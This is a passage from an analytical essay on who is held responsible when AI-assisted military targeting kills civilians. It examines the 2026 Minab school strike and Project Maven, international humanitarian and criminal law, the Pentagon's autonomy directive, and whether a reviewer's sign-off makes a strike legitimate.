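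The senators asked for the full report by 20 July. Kaine wrote separately on 24 July to ask who still had to sign off on it. By mid-September the Pentagon had raised the inquiry to a higher level but had published no findings. On 19 September, Press TV's *Pentagon probe finds ‘cascade of preventable failures’ behind US strike* (2026) attributed the quoted phrase to the internal inquiry and said that officials had known within hours that the US was responsible. Press TV is Iranian state media and has an obvious interest in the story, but its account resembles earlier American reporting.

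By the end of September, no public report had named anyone the military had disciplined for the strike, and the Pentagon had not publicly identified the officer who approved it.

### What part did Maven play?

It isn't clear that a machine nominated the Minab target. The Maven Smart System was in heavy use, and Klare reports that senior officials credited it with identifying top-priority targets in Iran and helping to choose the weapons. But that doesn't show what it did with this target.

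The most direct accusation, that Maven's algorithmic recommendations contributed to the attack, is in *AI-Assisted Targeting by Project Maven Leads to Civilian Deaths in Iran* (2026), an OECD incident database entry. The entry is weak evidence because it is AI-generated, and the OECD warns readers not to treat it as its official view.

Albergotti's sources, including former military officials, gave nearly the opposite account. They said the base would have been a deliberate target, probably from a list the US had compiled over decades, and that AI mostly helps to find unknown or moving targets. Baker (2026), in *AI got the blame for the Iran school bombing*, agrees that language models had nothing to do with the targeting, but is much more critical of the wider system. The heise online article *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* summarises his view that a system like Maven may have processed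 an outdated entry at high speed without enough human review.

A former senior defence official described a closer connection, saying that the intelligence agencies use Maven to build the target databases (Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike*). At the end of March, Democracy Now! reported that the Pentagon was investigating whether Maven had played a role in the strike. The Pentagon has not published an answer.

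These accounts conflict less than they seem to. People may have nominated the site by entering it in the database long before the war, and Maven may then have displayed it, ranked it or matched it with a missile. If so, Maven could have contributed to the strike without introducing an error, by helping a bad record reach a commander faster.

Maven could also have made the record look more trustworthy. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains that Maven replaced disconnected systems, and even printouts, with a single map that combines all the available sources. Reviewers who consult several systems know they may have missed one, but someone looking at a combined map might reasonably assume it includes everything the intelligence agencies know. The 2019 correction was in a tool with no link to the targeting database, so it may well have been missing from the map too.

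### From AI to analysts to commanders

AI was suspected first, and Baker describes how coverage centred on Anthropic's Claude model within days of the strike. The Pentagon was already in a public dispute with Anthropic, and the military had reportedly used Claude in capturing the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. A Philadelphia Inquirer columnist objected in *AI error or not, Iran school bombing is a permanent stain* (2026) that the debate over AI obscured the responsibility of the people who had fought the war.

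This accusation came mainly from critics and journalists rather than the Pentagon, whereas the usual fear is that armies will use a computer as a scapegoat. It may still have helped the people responsible, because articles about whether a chatbot chose the school left less attention for who had approved the target. But the military had good reason not to encourage the idea, since Cooper could hardly blame the software without casting doubt on his promise that humans would make the final decisions.

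On 18 March, Albergotti published the case for blaming the thousands of people who gather intelligence and study satellite photographs for target lists. His sources thought AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since it can process far more information and might have spotted the changes or found the school online. They may be right about what a better system could have done, but the software in use that day did not prevent the strike.

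This version of events is closest to Elish's theory because it clears the technology and blames the people who handle the data. In this version, one possible human failing is that analysts knew about the school but did not add it to the targeting database. Later reporting made that look less like carelessness, since one analyst had recorded the change but the military had not connected the system containing the record to the one commanders used. Still, blaming thousands of anonymous people differs from blaming one named reviewer, because it can protect a technology's reputation without ending anyone's career.

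By the summer, blame had moved up to senior commanders, who were the focus of CNN's reporting on the bypassed warnings. Adil Haque, a law professor at Rutgers, called the decision to attack on such old intelligence "inexcusable" (Consortium News' *US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre* (2026)). Shanahan told the *Los Angeles Times* that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. The *Wall Street Journal* had already warned that human review of lethal decisions was underfunded.

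The later explanation is better supported than the first two because it accounts for more of the evidence. An outdated entry explains why the school was on the list, but not why it remained there when the platform displayed warnings about old entries. The later explanation still relies heavily on anonymous sources, some of whom may work for agencies that want Central Command to take the blame. The commanders might answer that the DIA gave them a target marked as military and they were entitled to rely on that marking. That answer would be stronger if nobody had warned them about the age of the data.

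After the Minab strike, people blamed the AI first, then a large group of unnamed analysts, and finally the commanders. Elish would expect blame to start with the nearest human. One reason for the difference may be that AI was already controversial, while the public didn't know who the reviewers were. No reviewer could be identified the way the police could identify Rafaela Vasquez on the night of the crash.

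AI also served as an excuse in a different way, because the claim that a machine may have invented the evidence makes it unnecessary to discuss who chose the target. President Trump at first blamed Iran for the attack. In July he accepted that old intelligence or an American mistake might have caused it, but doubted that a report could be conclusive. He also suggested, without offering evidence, that images of American missile fragments at the site could be "AI generated". Carnegie Endowment (2026) research on the war describes all sides using the existence of AI fakes to dismiss real documentation.

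### Who has been punished?

| Case | Did software misidentify the target? | Official explanation | Known penalties |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patriot, 2003 | Yes | Classification criteria, training and equipment | None |
| Kunduz, 2015 | No | Human error, with failures of process and equipment | Administrative penalties for 16 people, up to the rank of general |
| Kabul, 2021 | No sign of it | Confirmation bias and poor communication | None |
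| World Central Kitchen, 2024 | No sign of it | Misidentification and breaches of procedure | A major and a colonel dismissed, three senior commanders reprimanded |
| Minab, 2026 | Disputed | None published | None reported by the end of September |

This record is closer to impunity than to a moral crumple zone. Only two of the five cases led to any known penalty, and in both, senior officers were penalized along with people below them, so no junior analyst or operator took the punishment alone. The Patriot crews, whose situation was most like a reviewer's, apparently weren't punished.

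Elish would most expect to find crumple zones in famous cases like these. Less prominent strikes seem to have even fewer consequences. In 2021, Azmat Khan of the *New York Times* published an investigation based on more than 1,300 Pentagon assessments of reported civilian casualties, mostly from the air war against Islamic State. None of the records the newspaper obtained included a finding of wrongdoing or disciplinary action.

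People seem to be penalised mainly when investigators find that someone broke a rule. Investigators found violations after the Kunduz and World Central Kitchen strikes, and people were penalised. After the Kabul strike, they found a flawed process but no violation, and nobody was penalised. The severity of the harm doesn't explain the difference, since more people died in Kabul than in the World Central Kitchen convoy. Political pressure may be part of the explanation, since most of the aid workers killed in the convoy were citizens of Western countries, whose governments immediately demanded answers. There are too few cases to separate these causes.

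If blame depends on breaking a rule, a lax procedure can protect everybody. A reviewer who follows a rule requiring only a 20-second check has not broken it, however many wrong names get through. Reviewers are in more danger where the written rule demands a thorough, independent examination but the daily workload makes one impossible, because investigators can then find a breach in almost any file they open. The Israeli military's reviewers are in that position if both the military's account of its directives and the Lavender officers' testimony are accurate. The military could then turn them into crumple zones whenever it needed to, although there is no public evidence that it has done so.

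The crumple-zone claim may still be true. Militaries often keep penalties for junior staff confidential, and a poor assessment or a cancelled promotion can end an analyst's career without appearing in any public report. Armed forces also usually investigate themselves, whereas the prosecutors who charged Vasquez had no stake in Uber's reputation or in hers. An outside court might treat a reviewer much more harshly.

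The Pentagon's report on Minab might focus on the commanders who reportedly ignored the alerts, or on the analysts who kept revalidating the site. If only the analysts are punished, Minab would be the clearest military example of a moral crumple zone so far.

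## Whom does the law hold answerable?

If the American military punished only the analysts who kept revalidating the Minab school as a target, it would probably do so for neglect of duty, because a war crimes case against them would be very hard to prove. International humanitarian law, which governs the conduct of war, places heavy duties on the people who choose targets. A state can breach those duties without any of its soldiers committing a crime, but those soldiers can still lose their careers.

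### Who has to verify a target?

The main rule is Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Those who "plan or decide upon" an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is not a civilian or a civilian object. They must also choose weapons and methods that limit harm to civilians, and refrain from attacks likely to cause excessive harm. Armed forces must take constant care to spare civilians throughout their operations.

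More than 170 states have joined the treaty, including Britain, France, Germany, Australia and Russia. The United States, Israel and Iran have not ratified it. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the Minab strike, treats Article 57 as binding custom, which would mean all three must follow it anyway.

The treaty doesn't define "plan or decide upon" or mention rank. On ratifying the treaty, Switzerland declared that these duties applied only to commanders of battalions and larger units, a reservation it would hardly have needed if the words already excluded junior staff. It dropped the reservation in 2005. In the American system, according to Just Security, targeting officers, military lawyers and the commander all share the duty to verify. A reviewer who decides whether a nomination goes forward therefore probably helps to plan the attack. An analyst who only listens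 for a male voice and passes on the answer is less clearly a planner. But if such people never count as planners, an army could escape the duty by dividing the work into small enough tasks.

Article 57 also requires forces to cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is civilian. When Britain ratified the treaty, it declared that this duty applies only to people who have the authority and the practical possibility to stop the attack. On that view, a reviewer does not have this duty if superiors ignore their refusals, so the authority test affects legal duties as well as moral blame.

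Who is answerable depends largely on who has to do "everything feasible". An analyst with 20 seconds per name may have done all that was feasible for them, while the officers who set the pace could feasibly have allowed 20 minutes. If so, the officers, not the analyst, breached Article 57. In the Minab case, Just Security says the use of years-old data is difficult to reconcile with the duty to verify, because the target was a fixed building and unclassified satellite images showed that its use had changed. It adds that a lawyer relying on the same data would not have found the mistake, which it sees as a sign of systemic rather than individual failure.

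### When is a wrong target a war crime?

Breaching Article 57 is not in itself a war crime. The best-known definitions of war crimes are in the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC). The United States, Israel and Iran are not members. ICC judges ruled in 2021 that the court's jurisdiction covers Gaza because Palestine has joined. An Israeli reviewer could therefore in principle stand trial at the court, although Israel disputes the ruling. The court could try an American for the Minab strike only if Iran accepted its jurisdiction or the UN Security Council, where the United States has a veto, referred the case.

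To prove the war crime of intentionally attacking civilians, a prosecutor must show that the accused directed an attack, that its object was civilians not taking a direct part in the fighting, and that the accused intended them to be its object. Article 30 of the Rome Statute defines the mental element as intent and knowledge. The accused must have been aware of relevant facts, such as the victim's civilian status, and must have either meant to cause the consequences or known that they would follow in the ordinary course of events.

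*Exploring the Impact of Automation Bias and Complacency on Individual Criminal Responsibility* (Coco, 2023) applies these rules to a drone that mistakes a civilian car for a military vehicle and asks its operator for permission to fire. The operator trusts the drone and agrees. Whether the operator "directed" the attack is debatable, and it is more debatable for a target reviewer, because a commander gives the order later. The people in the car were civilians, but the prosecution would probably fail on the mental element, because an operator who believed the drone did not know they were civilians and so could not have intended to attack civilians.

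Article 32 confirms this result. A mistake of fact excludes criminal responsibility if it means the accused lacked the required intent or knowledge. An honest mistake is enough even if it is unreasonable, though judges may take an absurd belief as a sign that the accused is lying. The mistake must also make a legal difference. Someone who attacks one civilian after mistaking him for another still intended to attack a civilian.

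Automation bias can therefore protect a reviewer, because the more they trust the software, the easier it is to show that they honestly believed it. McFarland, a lawyer Coco cites, suggests extending knowledge to include "wilful blindness", when people realise that something is very probably true but avoid confirming it so that they can deny knowing. The ICC has not adopted this reading, and Coco doubts that it would prove intent anyway. It would also fit the Lavender officers poorly, because they could expect about one name in ten to be wrong, so any particular name was probably right.

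A separate war crime covers attacks on military targets that cause clearly excessive harm to civilians. It raises a similar problem when software underestimates how many bystanders are present. To be guilty, the accused must have weighed the expected harm against the military advantage, and Coco thinks that someone who simply trusted the machine will usually not have done so.

### The dispute over recklessness

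Lawyers disagree about whether someone who knowingly risks hitting civilians can be guilty of attacking them. In the case of the Congolese politician Jean-Pierre Bemba, judges at the International Criminal Court required the accused to be almost certain that the crime would result, and held that accepting a risk was not enough. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) reads the court's decision in the Katanga case the same way.

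The Red Cross commentary on Additional Protocol I takes a broader view. It counts an attack on civilians as wilful if the attacker was not certain of hitting them but accepted the possibility, though it excludes ordinary negligence. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia followed this approach in the case of Stanislav Galić, who commanded the forces besieging Sarajevo. The UN mission's finding that the Minab strike was a reckless war crime also fits the broader view. Before the mission reported, Just Security applied the Rome Statute and called a war crimes prosecution unlikely on the facts then known.

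Nomination software makes the dispute harder because its overall error rate can be predictable. Like the Lavender officers, a reviewer who approves enough names can be almost certain that at least one is a mistake. That sounds like knowledge of what will happen in the ordinary course of events. The defence would answer that the crime concerns a particular attack, and that before each attack the reviewer thought the target was very probably lawful.

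A prosecutor might reply by citing the Katanga and Ntaganda judgments, in which the ICC treated an attack's indiscriminate nature as evidence of intent to attack civilians. Adopting a whole list with a known error rate could also look indiscriminate. No court seems to have accepted this argument for machine-nominated targets, and it would be stronger against the officers who adopted the list than against someone approving names one at a time.

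The table shows how the three possible mental standards might apply to a reviewer who approves a civilian as a target. It covers only the reviewer's state of mind, so a prosecutor would still have to prove the rest of the crime.

| What the reviewer thought | Intent and knowledge | Recklessness | Negligence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knew that he was a civilian | Met | Met | Met |
| Suspected that he was, but approved him anyway | Probably not met | Probably met | Probably met |
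| Knew the general error rate, but had no doubt about him | Not met | Disputed | Met if a careful reviewer would have checked further |
| Never considered that the software might be wrong | Not met | Not met | Met if a careful reviewer would have considered it |

Marta Bo, an expert in international criminal law, argued in *Autonomous Weapons and the Responsibility Gap in light of the Mens Rea* (2021) that a standard based on risk would better capture the wrongdoing of someone who knowingly accepts that an AI-assisted attack may kill civilians. But Bo concluded that most people working with such machines wouldn't have the state of mind that even this lower standard requires, because the technology changes the conditions in which they think and decide. Someone who trusts the software completely may never notice the risk, and so can't knowingly accept it.

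A recklessness standard could therefore be harder on the more conscientious reviewer. A reviewer who suspects a mistake, objects and then gives in to a superior has knowingly accepted the risk, while a colleague who never considered it has not. A negligence standard would make the colleague liable too, and Coco suggests that legislators consider one.

Kevin Jon Heller, a law professor, doubts that machines create a special problem here, because a soldier who honestly mistakes a vehicle for an enemy tank and attacks it commits no war crime either. Bo (2025), in *Countering the "Humans vs. AWS" Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, replies that we shouldn't accept the existing accountability gap as inevitable, since calling something a "mistake" can hide failures of a whole system. Both points seem right, since Heller describes how the law treats an honest error, while Bo is concerned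 with errors that an organisation produces regularly.

According to Bo, nobody had been prosecuted for war crimes committed with AI-enabled targeting systems as of 2025. Drawing on Elish's work, Bo asks whether courts will wrongly hold the operators of these systems responsible for taking known and unjustifiable risks. Present law does not hold most reviewers responsible, but a lower standard could make them liable before it made the people who designed their work liable.

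Bo borrows the idea of a "forced error" from Jonathan Kwik, another legal scholar. The person does make the error, and it may directly cause the failure, but earlier events in the system made it inevitable. A court could recognise such an error if it admitted evidence about workloads and thresholds, but might not if it looked only at who approved the target.

### Commanders without guilty subordinates

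American doctrine makes the commander responsible for validating targets, so the commander might seem the obvious person to try. Command responsibility, under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, makes military commanders liable for crimes by forces under their effective control if the commanders knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) describes this as indirect responsibility for a subordinate's unlawful conduct, based on the commander's own failure to act.

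If the reviewer made an honest mistake, however, there may be no crime for the commander to answer for. Coco sees some promise in holding superiors responsible for failing to control operators who trust machines too much, but doubts this can work if the operators lacked the mental element of a crime. The mistake can therefore protect both the reviewer and the person who arranged the conditions in which it happened.

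Article 28 requires that a military commander knew or should have known of the violation. Just Security instead applies to commanders the test for civilian superiors, who must have known of the violation or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated it. The bigger difficulty after Minab is showing that anyone under a military commander committed a crime at all.

Buchan and Tsagourias, whom Coco discusses, would remove that difficulty by treating any prohibited act as a crime for this purpose, even if nobody was personally guilty. A commander could then answer for an unlawful strike that resulted from a reviewer's honest mistake. Coco finds the idea appealing but reports no support for it in court decisions or other relevant practice. Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, propose instead that courts treat the software as a "digital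 subordinate".

A court can still try commanders for their own orders. The commanders who reportedly bypassed the alerts about old data before the Minab strike knew more than a reviewer who never saw the alerts. But an alert that an entry is old doesn't show that the building is a school, so bypassing it would be much better evidence of recklessness than of an intention to attack children.

### The reasonable commander

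Proportionality, the rule against attacks that cause excessive harm to civilians, requires a commander to weigh civilian harm against military advantage, even though the two have no common unit. Lawyers assess the decision by asking what a reasonable military commander would have done, meaning a trained and competent one who used the information available at the time in good faith.

In *Proportionality under Pressure*, Dorsey (2025) argues that decision-support systems strain this standard by encouraging commanders to treat a judgement as a calculation. One of Dorsey's main examples, which predates the current software, is the "non-combatant casualty cutoff value" that some armed forces have set. This is a number of expected civilian deaths below which a commander can approve a strike without asking a superior. An Israeli source told *+972* that officers needed no special permission to bomb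 anyone who had worn a Hamas uniform in the past year or two if the strike would kill no more than 20 civilians.

The cutoff determines who has to approve a strike, not whether the strike is lawful. But Dorsey worries that commanders will start to treat any number below it as acceptable, and that this habit will spread as software produces such estimates faster and for more targets. A commander may also keep relying on the software's first estimate after new information arrives, a tendency psychologists call anchoring. Dorsey also sees a risk of the deskilling that Ringquist and Thompson describe.

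Dorsey shows how the reasoning could go wrong but doesn't measure how often it does. The policy note relies on reported practice and research into how people make decisions, rather than on tests comparing commanders' proportionality decisions with and without software. An estimate can also help civilians by making a commander consider people whom the commander might otherwise overlook. Dorsey accepts that such tools sometimes help protect civilians.

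A wrong identification is more damaging than a poor estimate. Suppose a commander accepts five expected civilian deaths to kill an important militant. If the man targeted is actually the militant's brother, the strike kills six civilians and brings no military advantage, however carefully the commander weighed the expected deaths against the expected advantage.

Widespread use of the same software could also change what counts as reasonable, because if most trained commanders rely on it, doing so starts to look like normal professional conduct. To prevent this, a court would have to compare the accused with a careful commander rather than a typical one, as with the imaginary substitute for a negligent reviewer.

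The reviewer's approval may help the commander's defence, because commanders cannot check everything and can reasonably rely on competent staff. But that defence should depend on what the commander knows about how the reviewer checked the target. A commander who knows that the reviewer spent 20 seconds listening for a male voice has little reason to treat the approval as proof of who the man is.

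### Does Directive 3000.09 cover the software?

When American officials promise human control, they often cite the Department of Defense's policy on autonomous weapons, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*. It requires the designers of weapons with some autonomy to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Pentagon issued the directive in 2012 and reissued it on 25 January 2023. An official quoted by the Department of Defense called the new version "a clarification, not a major change".

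The directive gives a target reviewer little protection. It excludes systems "that are not weapon systems", so a program that only analyses data or nominates targets appears to fall outside it. The boundary is harder to draw when the same platform can send an approved target straight to a weapon, as parts of Palantir's software can. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues that the Pentagon should update its definitions.

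Even for weapons, the wording is about what a system's design allows. A system with a "reject" button might therefore satisfy the rule even if the schedule leaves nobody time to exercise judgement and use it. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that "appropriate levels of human judgment" has never had a clear definition.

A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered a revision of the directive, according to a letter from Senator Ruben Gallego (2026). His office said the Pentagon had 90 days to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". Gallego feared that a hurried rewrite would weaken testing and human judgement. The deadline was 3 September, but it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued a new version.

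The Senate Armed Services Committee has put similar language into its draft of the annual defence bill. The draft would bar the military from using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment", according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, so it would cover at least some decision-support systems. The draft didn't explain what that judgement would involve, and the bill had not reached the Senate floor when NOTUS reported on it.

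The draft would also require the systems it covers to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection, the Arms Control Association reports. Such records could help a reviewer show what was on the screen and what was missing. But the draft calls for systems that let "commanders and operators" exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force. Grouping commanders with operators could blur the line that American targeting doctrine draws between them, since a commander can change the review process and an operator usually can't.

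### The state pays, the soldier answers

A state can be responsible even if every individual has a defence. Under the 1907 Hague Convention on land warfare, which the United States has ratified, a state is responsible for all acts of its armed forces and may owe compensation if they break the rules. Nobody has to prove that a particular analyst intended to attack civilians.

The state may still deny that it broke the law. Just Security explains that the United States considers an attack lawful if it rested on a reasonable, good-faith belief about the target, even if the belief was wrong. Others hold that the target must actually have been military, whatever the attacker believed. Under the American view, the lawfulness of the Minab attack would depend on whether it was reasonable to rely on a database entry that was years out of date.

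Enforcement is usually political. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing 290 people. Coco mentions reports that this happened partly because the crew did not trust a computer's assessment, which is the reverse of automation bias. Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice, and the two governments settled in 1996. The United States agreed to pay $61.8 million for the Iranian victims without admitting legal liability.

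States must also investigate credible allegations that their forces committed war crimes. Just Security finds that reports of mass civilian casualties at Minab, together with the preliminary inquiry, were enough to trigger this duty. An investigation can expose a flawed system, but it also gives the military a reason to look for individuals it can discipline.

For American service members, the most suitable charge is dereliction of duty under Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice. A prosecutor has to show that the accused had a duty, knew or should have known about it, and wilfully or negligently failed to perform it, but does not have to prove an intention to hit a school. Just Security considers this the most realistic route to individual accountability for the strike, if investigators can trace the failure to update the data to a specific person.

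A reviewer's sign-off makes that connection easier. American doctrine, as Just Security reads it, requires targeting officers to use current data and examine intelligence from all sources instead of accepting an inherited label. If an officer signed off on the school after looking only at the label, the signature would identify who had the duty, and the file might contain evidence of the breach. There may be no comparable record of who failed to connect two databases in an earlier decade.

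The charge would still require fault. Negligence depends on what a reasonably careful person would have done in the same circumstances, so an impossible workload should be a defence. The commander who arranged that workload could face the same charge. There would be more evidence that the commander had a choice, though perhaps less evidence in any one target's file. The military code applies mainly to people in uniform, so it would usually not cover civilian intelligence analysts or the vendor's engineers.

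The military can also penalize a reviewer without a trial. Administrative penalties like those it used after Kunduz require much less proof than a conviction. The military could remove a reviewer from targeting work for poor performance even if a court-martial would have accepted that the reviewer had no time to do better.

Arizona could charge Rafaela Vasquez with negligent homicide, which doesn't require an intention to kill, so the public's complaint that she should have been watching the road was close to the legal accusation. The equivalent complaint against a target reviewer, that they should have checked the file, is not grounds for conviction under the Rome Statute if they honestly believed the target was military. It might be enough to establish dereliction of duty, and newspapers could certainly blame the reviewer for it. A reviewer whose name leaks may have no trial at which to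 show how many other targets they had to check that day.

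## Does a formal sign-off make the decision legitimate?

A reviewer's signature turns a name that software has put forward into a target that a person has approved, and everyone later in the kill chain relies on it. The signature could also end the reviewer's career if a strike leads to an inquiry, but most strikes never do. Whether anyone should rely on a sign-off depends partly on the kind of legitimacy they are looking for.

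### Four kinds of legitimacy

Someone who calls a strike legitimate may mean that the officer who approved it had the authority to do so, that the armed force followed its own procedure, that the public accepts the decision, or that the strike was morally justified. A strike can meet any one of these conditions without meeting the others.

Legal authority comes from holding an office. If the rules allow a colonel to order strikes, an order the colonel signs without reading is still an order, and a crew may normally act on it unless it is obviously unlawful. The attack may breach the laws of war, but the colonel still had the authority to give orders.

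Whether a sign-off satisfies the procedure depends on what the rule requires. If it requires only a signature, a reviewer can comply by signing a file without reading it. The Israeli military says its directives require an independent examination. Under such a rule, signing without one is a breach, even though the file looks the same.

Public acceptance requires people to believe that somebody judged the case, whether or not anybody did. Admiral Cooper's promise that humans would make the final decisions could reassure voters even if those humans had only seconds per target. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) cites a study by Martin and Waldman in which people saw legal decisions as less legitimate the more AI contributed to them. But their views depended far more on whether the data was gathered for that particular decision or aggregated by a third party. If people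 judge targeting the same way, a human signature would reassure them somewhat, but the data's source would matter more.

Moral justification is the hardest kind of legitimacy to get from a signature, because approving an attack on a civilian doesn't make him a fighter. Somebody needs good enough reasons to think that the person is a proper target and that the attack is important enough to justify the likely harm to bystanders. An officer who approves names blindly may sometimes hit a real militant, but has still risked people's lives without good reason. The officer who signs doesn't need to know the reasons personally, but must have good grounds for trusting whoever does.

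### The case for relying on a signature

Parliaments pass laws that few of their members have read in full, and the laws still bind everyone. If an order's force depended on what the officer who approved it was thinking, a pilot would have to find that out before taking off. Lawyers for the American government defended a similar principle in a dispute over livestock fees that led to the Supreme Court's *Morgan v. United States* (1936). They argued that the administration might be paralysed if people could challenge an order by alleging that officials had not thought hard enough about it. They said it was enough to presume that officials do their duty and "take full legal responsibility for their decisions".

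Commanders have always relied on staff work. A general who orders an artillery barrage doesn't personally measure the distances or question the scouts, and no modern commander could redo the work of the translators and imagery analysts behind a target file. People still regard the decision as the commander's. On this view, the same is true when a commander relies on software without redoing its analysis.

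A signature also makes someone answerable for the strike. Signers have a reason to be careful because their names are on the file, and investigators know whom to question if the target was wrong. If nobody had to sign, an army could more easily claim that the system had made the choice.

In *Why the "First AI War" is Still a Human Struggle* (Global Security Review, 2026), Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Fecteau, an American information operations officer, defends current practice. He argues that targeting is still a command process in which software sorts and ranks the information, analysts verify it, lawyers review it and the commander decides. He cites the US Army's targeting manual, FM 3-60, which gives commanders the final say on targeting and on how much risk to accept. Machines, he writes, "do not inherit command responsibility". But he worries that the software's recommendations look so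 certain that people will increasingly confirm its logic instead of challenging it.

All of this is more convincing for a commander's sign-off than for a reviewer's. A commander signs to give an order, which can be valid whatever the commander was thinking. A reviewer signs to confirm that somebody has checked the target, and that confirmation is false if nobody did.

The argument from staff work depends on that statement being true. A commander can reasonably skip the evidence if a reviewer has already examined it. But according to the Lavender officers, reviewers skipped the evidence because the army had approved the system's lists. If commanders relied on those reviewers, perhaps nobody ever examined the evidence against a particular man.

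### What is the reviewer there to do?

Crootof and two other American law professors think policymakers often add a human to an automated process without deciding what that human is for. They list nine roles the human might play, and one person can play several at once. The table applies their list to target review.

| Role | What the reviewer would contribute | Must the reviewer judge each case? |
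| --- | --- | --- |
| Corrective | Catching wrong nominations | Yes |
| Resilience | Stopping the process if the software malfunctions | No, but they must judge the system |
| Justificatory | Giving reasons for the decision | Yes, if the reasons are to be the real ones |
| Dignitary | Making sure that a person has considered the target as a person | Yes |
| Accountability | Answering for the result | Only if the blame is to be fair |
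| Stand-in | Showing that the army has done something about the risk | No |
| Friction | Slowing the process down | No |
| "Warm body" | Keeping a job for a human analyst | No |
| Interface | Passing the software's results to other people | No |

A reviewer who never looks at the evidence can still fill several of these roles. Crootof and colleagues suspect that many humans in automated processes are currently stand-ins. They discuss Elish's moral crumple zone under accountability, and say it may be fair to hold the human responsible if that person has the power, information, judgement and time to make the final decision. These conditions are close to the four tests of control.

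Even a reviewer who does judge each case may not improve the results enough. Crootof and colleagues describe a Michigan system that accused people of unemployment fraud and took money from their wages and tax refunds, at first without human involvement. An audit later found that 93% of its accusations were wrong. Where a human had reviewed the accusation, 44% were wrong. The reviewers apparently reduced the errors, but their sign-off was still weak evidence of fraud.

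The role of justifying a strike matters most to the people it affects. Marijan, in *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, worries that judgement in war is becoming procedural rather than reflective. She discusses Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student killed by an American strike in Iraq in 2024. The Independent and Airwars identified him as the first publicly known victim of an airstrike in which officials acknowledged using AI-assisted targeting. His family could reasonably ask why anyone thought he was a proper target, and telling them that an authorised officer approved the strike wouldn't answer their question.

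### How review can protect a bad system

Green (2021) argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that requiring a human check can make matters worse. He surveyed 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents that called for human oversight of government algorithms. He found that most research suggests people can't reliably do what these policies require. The policies therefore give agencies a false sense of security about using flawed software and shift responsibility from the leaders who adopted it to the staff who operate it.

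With a formal sign-off, an agency can praise an algorithm's accuracy and, when criticized, point to the staff who review its output. Austria's public employment service praised the objectivity and precision of an algorithm that helps decide what support job seekers receive. When the public objected, the agency called it a mere "second opinion" that staff had to review. A military could likewise praise its software for finding targets that analysts would miss, then answer complaints by saying that an analyst approves every target.

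Green's example from Detroit fits both claims about target reviewers. Police there arrested an innocent Black man after a facial recognition system matched him to a suspect. The companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the officers for relying on the match without a proper investigation, and the chief said that the detective and the commanding officer had faced discipline. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the officers could have investigated more thoroughly, but holds the chief and the vendors more responsible because they chose to use the system.

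Green's evidence doesn't fully apply to targeting. He cites studies in which people who overrule algorithms tend to make the results worse, including judges who overrule them in punitive and racially biased ways. A judge can depart from a score in either direction, but a target reviewer can overrule the algorithm only by rejecting a nomination. A mistaken rejection spares an enemy, which may lead to deaths later, but it doesn't kill a civilian. So even fairly poor reviewers might protect some civilians if they felt free to refuse. Green also argues that oversight rules make the public and policymakers less suspicious of the software, but he infers this from how agencies and courts justify it and doesn't measure what people believe.

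### Is the legitimacy illusory?

Rosa Villar, a doctoral candidate in international law, makes the most direct case against the target reviewer's sign-off in *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line*. She argues that an armed force needs the public to see it taking due care to spare civilians. Due care means verifying targets, and in ambiguous cases verification depends on the circumstances. A civilian who takes part in the fighting, for example, loses protection only while doing so. But software that generates target profiles selects the features it has found relevant and leaves out the context that would give them meaning, so the reviewer receives a conclusion without the facts needed to test it. Villar concludes that approving the profile isn't due care and gives the decision only the illusion of legitimacy. She thinks such software can threaten human judgement as much as an autonomous weapon does.

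A reviewer with independent evidence is a good test of this argument. Suppose that before looking at the score, an analyst watches recent drone footage, listens to the man's calls and reads an informant's report, none of which the software used. The analyst writes down a conclusion and rejects the man as a target unless this evidence supports targeting him. The analyst has clearly made a judgement about him, even though the software proposed him.

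Villar blames the automatic generation of profiles, which suggests that even this approval would be hollow. But she also accepts that people can exercise real judgement with tools that only present information. Her argument is therefore strongest where the profile replaces the evidence, as it did for an officer who listened only for a male voice, and much weaker where the profile prompts someone to investigate.

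The evidence has to be independent, though, because a second database that copied its phone numbers from the first would give the analyst no new information. Küsters and Conradie point out that an enemy who feeds false signals to the software could lead a reviewer to approve a plausible target that the enemy had in effect chosen. The approval would still be formally in order. If the reviewer also had independent evidence, the enemy would have to corrupt that too.

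Independent evidence doesn't guarantee a good judgement either. The team that killed Zemari Ahmadi in Kabul had hours of its own surveillance and still mistook him for a bomber.

Villar defines legitimacy in war in terms of public perception, and "illusory" is also the wrong word for that kind of legitimacy. If people accept a strike because they wrongly believe that an analyst checked it, their acceptance is real but undeserved, and it may not survive a news report about how the checks worked. Villar also describes the move to decision-support systems as an attempt to win public approval for controversial technology. Some officials may think that way, but armies have an obvious military reason to want more targets faster.

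Long before armies used software to nominate targets, courts were dealing with people who signed things they hadn't examined. The four disputes below involved livestock fees, detention, mortgages and a loan.

### The secretary who had not heard the evidence

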